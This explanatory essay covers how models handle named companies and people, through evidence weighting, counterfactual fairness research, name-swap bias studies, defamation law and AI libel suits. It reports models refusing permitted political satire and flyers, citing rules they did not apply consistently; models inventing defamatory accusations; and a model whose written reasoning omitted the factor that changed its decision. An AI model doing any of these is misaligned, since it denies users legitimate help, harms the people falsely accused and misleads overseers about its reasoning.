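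How much the record matters also depends on the other evidence. Park illustrates this with the Simpson trial, where the defence used evidence of a detective's attitudes to suggest that he had planted a glove. On Park's curve, that evidence adds little when nothing else points to planting, more as other signs accumulate, and less again when there are so many signs that it becomes redundant. The running case follows a similar pattern. A likelihood ratio of three raises a probability of 1% to only about 3% and a probability of 99% to 99.7%, but it raises 20% to 43%. A model therefore has most reason to discuss a company's past when the facts of the present episode leave real doubt.

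### Famous names, slanted coverage and thin disguises

Of the 1,000 imagined companies, 860 have no record of concealment, and 140 of those delayed on purpose. Learning that a company's record is clean should therefore lower the probability of deliberate delay from 20% to about 16%. But a model may have many articles about one company and none about another. Finding nothing about an obscure firm doesn't show that its record is clean, so the probability should stay close to 20%. In *Michelson*, Jackson described a similar rule for character witnesses. A witness could testify that he had heard nothing against the defendant only if he knew the man's surroundings well enough to have heard any ugly rumours.

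So a famous company and an unknown one may deserve different probabilities after the same delay. The difference can favour either company, since the famous one may have a long history of prompt warnings. But fame can also distort the estimate. Park warns of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A model could make a similar mistake if much of the text about a company covers one spectacular scandal and very little covers hundreds of ordinary recalls.

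Coverage may also be slanted. Suppose newspapers in one country report every complaint about a foreign manufacturer and ignore similar complaints about a domestic one. The foreign company will look worse in the press even if both behave identically. The model needs to estimate how likely these reports would be if the company had hidden nothing. If hostile newspapers would have printed them anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the reports should barely change the probability. Ten articles that repeat one allegation count as one piece of evidence. A court finding or a regulator's data on every manufacturer is better evidence, although regulators may inspect some companies more often than others. When the model cannot tell how slanted its sources are, it should change its estimate less and tell the user why.

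The last difficulty is that a hypothetical can identify a company without naming it. A user may leave out the name but mention the product, the month and the founder's resignation, so that anyone who followed the news could recognise the company. Suppose the model is 90% sure that it is the company with the record of concealment, and would put the chance of a deliberate delay at 20% for any other. Its probability of a deliberate delay is then already about 41% before it learns the name, and rises only to 43% afterwards. Someone comparing the two answers might conclude that the model ignores names, when its first answer already reflected its guess about which company it was.

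The guess may also be wrong, and then one company's history influences the answer about another. A model should base its conditional verdict on what the user stipulated, however obvious the disguise. If it uses outside facts to estimate what probably happened, it should state them as added assumptions ("if the company had hidden faults before, a deliberate delay becomes more likely"). The user can then accept or reject them without the model naming anyone. A tester has to deal with the problem earlier, by changing the identifying details and then asking the model which company it thinks the case describes.

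## Counterfactual fairness and the routes from a name to an answer

A name can change an answer in several ways at once, for example through a company's record and its reputation. Comparing the answers before and after the name is revealed shows only the combined effect. Researchers who study discrimination by computer systems have the same problem with race and sex, and have developed a mathematical way to separate the routes by which an attribute affects a decision.

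### The same decision in a different world

The best-known definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, had been different. In symbols, for every possible decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute:

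P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value, and a′ is a value they might have had. X represents the other observable facts about the person, and x their values. U represents unobserved background causes that the attribute does not affect. Ŷ is the system's decision or prediction. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value, so Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the decision the system would make about someone with that background if the attribute were a′. P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Both sides have the same condition after the bar because the definition compares decisions about the same actual person, not about two people from different groups.

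Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let a driver's liking for red cars be X = U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. For a member of the group with X = 5, the calculation has three steps:

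1. Infer the background (abduction). Since 5 = U + 2, the driver's aggressiveness is 3.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set A to 0 and leave U at 3.
3. Recompute (prediction). The liking for red cars falls to 3, and the insurer's formula gives a new price.

An insurer that charges $100 per point of X would charge this driver $500, but would have charged him $300 if he had belonged to another group. The price is unfair by the definition even though the insurer never asked about race. An insurer that charges $100 per point of X − 2A would charge him $300 whichever group he belonged to, but it has to use his race to do so. Leaving out an attribute therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and neither does leaving a company's name out of a hypothetical, since a model may recognise the company from the product and the month.

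For a reveal, A is the company's identity, X includes whatever depends on that identity, such as the company's record and press coverage, and Ŷ is the model's answer. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the attribute A does not affect. A model that followed this rule would ignore the company's record. Ignoring the record is right for the conditional verdict, but the rule would also exclude the sound inference that raised the chance of a deliberate delay from 20% to 43%.

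### Permitted and forbidden routes

The standard example of a permitted route comes from university admissions. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants. But women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into, and once statisticians accounted for department choice, women did slightly better than men. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable, meaning that the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute can reach it by a route that no resolving variable blocks.

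Kilbertus and colleagues also define proxies, which are things the attribute influences and which should not affect the decision. A name is one of their examples, and the language an applicant speaks at home is another. With R for the decision and N for the name, a system does not discriminate by name if, for any two names n and n′,

P(R | do(N = n)) = P(R | do(N = n′))

The word "do" expresses a name swap formally. It means that somebody sets the name instead of observing which name a person has.

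A sceptical default forbids every route from the attribute to the decision except those through a resolving variable, while a more generous default permits every route except those through a proxy. The sceptical default suits the conditional verdict, where the model must explain any change. The generous one works better for beliefs about what happened, since nobody can list in advance every fact that might be evidence. It would forbid only the routes through the name alone and through any reputation that adds nothing to the record.

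The mathematics does not determine which variables are resolving. According to Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), marking variables is a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". For example, a user may name the woman who approved the six-week wait, and the model may have information that she was the company's head of safety. A head of safety has a duty to warn customers, which an accountant in the same building does not, so her job is a good reason to judge her more severely, though her fame is not. The same reason would apply equally to anyone else in that job, and the user could have stipulated the job without naming her.

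Some variables carry both fair and unfair influence. Press coverage of a company, for example, depends partly on what the company did and partly on how famous it is. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Chiappa and Gillam call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. Their method estimates how much of each mixed variable came by an unfair route, removes that part and uses the rest. Suppose newspapers print three times as many critical articles about a famous company as about an obscure one that behaved the same way. A model could then treat nine articles about the famous company as it would treat three about the obscure one, instead of ignoring all nine. If every route counts as unfair, this definition is the same as that of Kusner and colleagues, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022)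 points out.

### Two points of blame

To separate the routes, for example, a tester can ask a model to rate how much blame a company deserves for the six-week wait, on a scale from 0 to 10. The case gives no reason for the wait. The tester tries three versions of the case.

| Version of the case | Blame |
|---|---|
| Unnamed company, no record given | 7 |
| Invented name, with the real company's record spelled out | 6 |
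| Real name, with the same record spelled out | 5 |

The record is good, since the company warned its customers within days about each of its last five faults. Adding it lowers the score from 7 to 6. Replacing the invented name with the real one lowers the score by another point, although the record on the page stays the same. One point of the change therefore comes from the record and the other from the name.

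The first point can be justified. Suppose the user's story leads the model to put the chance of a deliberate delay at 75%, and suppose a deliberate delay deserves a blame rating of 8 and an innocent one 4. The expected blame is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. If such a record is three times as likely when the delay is innocent as when it is deliberate, the odds of a deliberate delay fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and the expected blame falls to 6. But if the case had stated that the delay was deliberate, the model should have answered 8 in all three versions.

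The second point may be unjustified. By the same arithmetic, a score of 5 means a 25% chance of a deliberate delay, or odds of 1 to 3, so the real name has shifted the odds by another factor of three. The model gave the name as much weight as the company's whole written record. That could be correct. The model may have information from a regulator's report that the company spent the six weeks tracing a batch of faulty parts, which the tester left out because they didn't know about it. In that case, a true fact would account for the second point, and the name would only have led the model to that fact.

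To find out, the tester can ask the model what else it knows about the company, check the facts, and add the relevant ones to the version with the invented name. If that score also drops to 5, the facts account for the difference, rather than the name itself. If it stays at 6, the suspicion grows but isn't proven, because the model's list may leave out something that influenced the answer. The invented name may also have affected the score, for instance by making the case look like an exercise. Models also give varying answers to identical questions, so the tester needs to run each version many times before drawing a conclusion from a one-point gap.

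Someone who skipped the middle version could also miss favouritism. If the real record is bad and raises the score from 7 to 8, and the real name then lowers it back to 7, the first and last versions get the same score and the model looks impartial.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) found cancellations of this kind in hiring. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés in which age, sex, race, education, experience, name and home state occur together about as often as they do among American workers. Four language models scored the text résumés for suitability from 0 to 100, and four models that can read images scored pictures of them. Yu and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect of sex or race passed through education and experience, which they counted as permitted, through name and address, which they counted as forbidden, and through neither. In 6 of 120 combinations of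 model, occupation, format and attribute, effects in opposite directions roughly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed them. In 53, the permitted and forbidden routes both carried part of the effect. The estimates depend on the causal model, and Yu and colleagues describe their sorting of the variables as one plausible choice among several.

### When a swap should change the answer

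A tester also has to decide which pairs of cases should get the same answer. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) faced this question in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, which tested software that detects abusive comments. Their baseline system gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, though the two sentences should get the same score. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores, because people use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

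They then trained the system to give similar scores when one identity term replaced another. On harmless comments, the average gap between such pairs fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and overall accuracy barely changed. But among toxic comments containing identity terms, the system missed 83 that the baseline had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. It caught 20 that the baseline had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues also tried applying the training only to harmless comments, where asymmetry should be rare. The system learned to ignore identity terms in toxic comments too, where the gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Similarly, a model trained to ignore company names in conditional verdicts could also start to ignore them when a user asks about a company's record.

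The running case also has asymmetric pairs. If a tester replaces the name of a pacemaker manufacturer with that of a garden chair manufacturer, a six-week delay may go from inexcusable to tolerable, because changing the name also changes the product. The tester has to state the product and the danger, or choose two companies that make the same thing.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to differences that should affect an answer. A model that treats all groups identically could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed. They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as American law on when an employer may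 take religion into account. The other four are about values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. DiffAware measures how often the model picks the correct group when a question calls for a distinction. CtxtAware is the number of correct distinctions divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model drew where it should have treated the groups alike, so a model that draws distinctions everywhere scores lower. Random guessing gives one third on either score.

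The tests covered ten models from 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either DiffAware or CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered DiffAware scores, even on questions of fact. For example, after being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

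Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the value questions with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. So they had each model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. This two-step method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark pairings.

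But a high DiffAware score alone can't show good judgement, because a model that distinguished between groups in every question could get full marks. In the first stage, the models decided whether group membership mattered, which it should have in exactly half the questions. GPT-5.6 Luna decided that it mattered in 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation, while Llama-3-8B decided that it mattered in at least 98% of every set. On two of the four benchmarks, giving the models the correct first-stage answer hardly improved their final choices over giving them the wrong one.

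The answers to many of the value questions are also contestable, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept. Their design is useful even to someone who rejects those values. If a test contains only pairs that deserve equal answers, a model can score well by ignoring names, even where a name provides good evidence. A test for company names therefore also needs pairs that deserve different answers.

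### Whether a swap leaves the same person behind

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the counterfactual approach is wrong from the start. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes about New York made up as a white man. The approach similarly treats race as something one could switch in an otherwise identical person. Kohler-Hausmann argues that social meanings and practices constitute a racial category. If we imagine a Black applicant as white but hold his neighbourhood, his schooling and other people's treatment of him fixed, it is unclear whom we are describing.

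Kohler-Hausmann's criticism extends to Judea Pearl, whose mathematics of causation Kusner and colleagues use. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, Pearl cites a court's view that a discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have treated someone of another race the same way, with nothing else changed. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no such comparison can detect discrimination. In her view, the word "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so applying it requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of how people in them ought to be treated.

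One reply is that the cause is perceived race. An employer forms a belief about an applicant's race from the application, and an experimenter can change that belief without changing the applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers on causal inference, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination in the legal sense. Whether they are right matters because these studies can support or discredit a claim in court. Another reply uses path-specific methods, which let race act through housing, schooling and other institutions. But a second essay in Phenomenal World objects that these methods still begin by switching race from one value to another. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) instead treats race as a high-level summary of many more specific features, so anyone who uses a causal model has to specify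 what race consists of.

Testers of language models can reply more simply that a name swap tests what the model does when one word replaces another, which makes sense whatever race or a company turns out to be. Garg and colleagues point out that they change words in a text, not anybody's identity. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend studying proxies such as names partly because people can actually change them.

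Under this reply, the experiment still works but shows less than people want it to. A gap between two answers is a fact about the model, but showing that the gap is unfair takes a moral argument, as Kohler-Hausmann says. Her objection also applies fully to real names. A tester cannot ask about a famous company "with everything else the same", because using the name also brings in much of what the model associates with it. That is why the blame example needed a version with an invented name, and why its last point remained suspect.

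### Names that signal a group

Invented names have no record attached, so they make a cleaner test. Calling the manager Emily in one conversation and Lakisha in another adds no evidence about the six-week wait. But the names may still suggest a race, and people respond to that. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back fictitious applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names.

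In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to their company's chatbot, ChatGPT. They varied the user's name, so they measured the effect of who is asking, not of who a case is about. Because ChatGPT can store a user's name, they could take the first message of a real chat and generate new replies as if the user had a different name. Another language model then compared the replies for harmful stereotypes, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse. The study counted stereotypes in both directions and reported the difference, because replies also vary by chance. It covered millions of chats, six models and 66 common tasks.

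The effects were small. Across random English prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies, and the accuracy and clarity of the replies did not differ measurably between groups. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged above 2%, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The final stage of training, which rewards a model for preferred answers, had reduced the bias by a factor of 3 to 12. OpenAI has since replaced all six models, so these figures are historical. The method could not follow a conversation past the first message, and its ratings agreed less well with human judgements for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes.

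A low rate in ordinary chats does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first had models read a résumé and decide whether to interview the candidate. When instructed not to discriminate, the models showed almost no difference between names that suggested Black and white candidates, or women and men. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instruction, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

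Small changes to a prompt that have nothing to do with the candidate can determine whether a name affects the answer by a forbidden route. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered a prompt about a job at Meta with only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, then returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

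The models' explanations did not help reveal the favouritism. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signals of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. This is a serious problem for catching favouritism by asking a model to justify itself. Comparing the decisions gave more reliable evidence, since a plausible justification may leave out the factor that changed the decision.

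Karvonen and Marks also tried to block the effect of race and sex inside the model. They found the directions in a model's activations that separated the groups, and moved every input's activations to the midpoint along those directions as the model ran. This usually cut the gap between groups to under 1 point and always to under 2.5, even when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method suits decisions in which race and sex should never count, but it would work badly for a question about a company's history, where the model needs much of the information that the name provides.

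Newer work confirms that names matter, but the group they favour varies between studies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve identities, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. All five models gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 1% and 3%. Most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Karvonen and Marks had found an interview gap in the opposite direction. Both results can hold because the two studies used different models, prompts and decisions.

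The salary gap also had more than one cause. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives for 300 of the résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was large enough to detect, it made up between about a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. Without the second experiment, readers might have attributed the whole gap to the name, title and pronouns.

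The way a prompt signals identity can change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of telling a model about a user, from stating the user's gender outright to giving only a name. Very explicit statements produced stronger bias than subtler ones, although real users may seldom write them. Similarly, a tester who writes "this case is about" followed by a company's name may get a larger shift than a user who mentions the company in passing.

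## Defamation law and claims about a named person

Defamation law covers false statements that harm the reputation of a person or a company. If a model learns that a hypothetical is about a real company and repeats its first answer word for word, the company may have grounds to sue. The law gives the model good reasons to change some parts of its answer, but hardly any to change the conditional verdict.

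### How a name turns a story into an accusation

Each American state has its own defamation law, within limits set by the US Supreme Court. A claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact.
2. The statement was "of and concerning" the claimant, meaning that a reader would take it to be about them.
3. The statement reached at least one other person.
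4. The defendant was at fault, at least through carelessness.

Many claimants must also prove harm. Delaware lists injury as an element of defamation, but Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, notes that a claimant there does not have to prove a specific financial loss for certain kinds of accusation. A chat with one user is enough to meet the third requirement, that the statement reach someone else, unless that user is the person the statement is about.

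A hypothetical usually fails the second requirement. If the user invented the company, the answer is about no one real. If he has a real company in mind, he will connect the answer with it, but the legal question is whom a reader would reasonably take the speaker to mean. A user who has withheld the name knows that the model isn't referring to any particular company. That protection no longer applies once he reveals the name.

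A writer can be liable for defamation without using the person's real name. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court considered Gwen Davis Mitchell's novel about nude group therapy. Mitchell had attended sessions run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim after signing an agreement not to write about them. She called her therapist Simon Herford, made him a psychiatrist and gave him long white hair, while Bindrim's was short. The court still upheld a verdict for Bindrim, because people who knew his sessions could recognise him and the novel showed the therapist treating patients worse than he had. A dissenting judge objected that Bindrim was relying on the similarities to show that Herford was him, then treating the differences as false statements about him.

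A thinly disguised hypothetical can combine true and false details. If the details point to a real company, the user may reasonably assume that the model has recognised it. The model should then word its factual statements as carefully as if the user had named the company.

### Public figures, private people and opinions

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court's most important defamation case, also involved someone the text did not name. In 1960, *The New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement that contained errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It found too little evidence that the advertisement was about Sullivan, and reasoned that if criticism of a government department were treated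 as criticism of its head, almost any such criticism could count as libel.

The Court also held that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court later applied the rule to public figures outside government.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine had falsely portrayed Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a communist. The Supreme Court held that states could let a private person, unlike a public figure, win compensation for actual harm without proving actual malice, as long as they required some fault, such as negligence. It reasoned that public figures can usually reach an audience to answer a false story, and that most of them have chosen a public role.

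The same sentence, backed by the same evidence, can be riskier when it is about a café owner than about a senator. This is a fair reason for a model to consider who a person is when making claims about them, and it calls for more care with people who have less power.

An accusation can be defamatory even if the speaker calls it an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper column suggested that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a fight at a match. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the column as opinion, explaining that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker has facts showing that Jones lied. The First Amendment protects exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally and statements that nobody can prove false.

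This rule protects conditional verdicts well. No evidence about a kettle maker could disprove the judgement that a company should not wait six weeks to warn people of a dangerous fault. "I think this company hid the fault" is different, because the company's records might disprove it. The word "if" also does not protect everything in its sentence. For example, "If the managers lied again, that was wrong" asserts that they have lied before.

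Attributing an accusation to the user, as in "On your account, the company waited," helps make clear that the model has no independent knowledge. But under the traditional rule, someone who repeats a libel can be liable for it even if they say where they heard it. The risk is small while the model is talking to the person who made the accusation, but it grows when that person asks for a post that thousands of strangers may read.

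### Court cases about AI-generated falsehoods

The best-known early case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving a gun rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

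Walters was a public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice. According to Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, the court also accepted that the company had not been negligent, because it worked hard to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to offer much guidance. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in bringing such a suit.

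Later courts have been less willing to dismiss cases because of disclaimers. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta and Google. In *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he alleged that Meta's AI had told people he took part in the January 6, 2021, Capitol riot. He and Meta settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise the company on AI bias.

Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not argue that the statements are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge decides only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling leaves that question open. Starbuck can now start gathering evidence.

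The main difference from Walters's case is that Starbuck had complained. He says he wrote to Google twice before any of the 22 statements appeared, and that its legal department received both letters. He will still have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about it. A complaint to the company can help prove this. Telling the model in a chat that it is wrong is much weaker evidence, because the company's staff may never read the conversation.

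Adams also declined to disregard the chatbot's own statements that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has followed these cases, called such "admissions" red herrings in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). His view is more convincing as a matter of evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal conviction can also invent a user count, and the résumé experiments showed that a model's explanation may poorly reflect what influenced its decision.

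A federal court in Illinois also let part of James Keene's case against Google go ahead in September 2026. Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that the AI Overview summaries above Google's search results said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google argued that a warning about mistakes meant the summaries were not statements of fact, but the judge found that whether users had seen one was in dispute. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. His amended complaint of October 14 alleges that false statements continued until late September, long after he first reported the problem. He has not yet proved these allegations.

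Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case because it appears to be a private claimant with measurable losses. Google's AI Overviews included the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the company's court complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract despite the chief executive's assurances. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. He did not decide whether the summaries were defamatory.

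In Germany, by contrast, a claimant can get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court granted such an order to a publisher and its subsidiary. Users who searched for either name with the word "scam" saw AI Overviews describing the company as known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, Google's system had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud. Connor reports that the judges rejected the defence that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that by October a second German court had also treated an AI answer as the platform's own speech.

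A model could easily make the Munich error after learning which company a hypothetical is about, because it may recall true facts about a different company with a similar name. Before it uses a record of concealment as evidence, it needs to check that the record belongs to the right company.

### The running case, rewritten

Suppose the user names Pellworth, an invented kettle maker, and the model has only the user's account of the episode. Its answer might change as follows.

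| Part of the answer | Before the reveal | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional verdict | "If the fault could hurt people, six weeks was too long, unless the company needed the time to trace the buyers." | "If Pellworth knew of a fault that could hurt people, six weeks was too long, unless it needed the time to trace the buyers." |
| Claim about the person | "The company left its customers in the dark for six weeks." | "You say that Pellworth waited six weeks. I have no other source for that." |
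| Belief about the facts | "The managers may have been protecting their sales." | "I have no evidence about why Pellworth waited." |
| Help with a public post | "This company hid a dangerous fault from us." | "Pellworth told me about the fault in my kettle on May 14. When did the company find it?" |

The verdict rests on the same standard and allows for the same excuse in both answers. The other three rows change because the words would now refer to a real business if Pellworth existed. In the rewritten post, the customer says only what they can vouch for and asks the company for the missing date. This may also get a more useful reply than an accusation would.

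A hedge within a sentence is more useful than a general warning at the bottom of the screen because it shows the reader which statement is uncertain and stays with the sentence if someone copies it elsewhere. Because courts have treated disclaimers so differently, a developer would be unwise to rely on the general warning alone.

Hedges can also mislead. If a court has found that Pellworth hid the fault, the model should say so plainly and name the court. Calling the finding "alleged" would suggest more doubt than the evidence supports.

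### When caution protects the powerful

A developer that cares only about its legal bills will be most cautious about the people most likely to sue. Suppose a false accusation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit if it is about a billionaire, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it is about a café owner. If the suits cost the same to defend, the developer saves a hundred times as much on average by preventing the error about the billionaire, though the error about the café owner may do more harm. This incentive conflicts with the rule in *Sullivan*, which leaves more room for criticism of powerful people.

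Laws against insulting rulers strengthen this incentive. A model that followed the strictest of them everywhere would restrict users in countries where such criticism is legal. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, looked for signs of this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026).

In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the prompts targeted a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer or a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no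 opinion, and two asked for content about violence. The Board ran each prompt five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

The models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. Allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. That estimate is imprecise because the sample included only ten places, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 3 to 27.

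Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of these requests about the restrictive group and 16% about the permissive one. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none about either group. The Board's text and one of its tables give conflicting rates for several other models, so those figures are less reliable. Most of the developers have since released newer models.

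When the models refused, they often cited rules that they did not apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and in one reply said it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not violate Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

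Some of these refusals have a better reason. The flyer prompt began by describing a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that somebody would hand the flyer out in Bangkok, where doing so might lead to a prison sentence. The Board warns that people planning a protest in Brisbane against events in China might get less help, but its flyer prompt did not describe such a protest. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and nearly every model that refused anything refused limericks less often than flyers.

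Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, so concern for safety does not explain its higher rate. Perhaps the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, regardless of its laws. The Board could not determine the causes of any of these differences but suggests that training text, later training and company policy may all contribute.

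Training text could affect a model's answers even if nobody intended it to. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, of how government-influenced text affects models. ChatGPT told the researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

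The Board's opinion questions produced a different pattern. The models refused 41% of them for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to say users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in the restrictive group, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 in the permissive group.

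Those answers combine two judgements that a user needs separately. The danger of arrest is a reason to stay at home, but it does not weaken the complaint against the government. The prompt required a yes or no, which made the two harder to separate, although it also invited the models to explain their answers. A good answer would say that the grievances are serious and that joining the protest could be dangerous.

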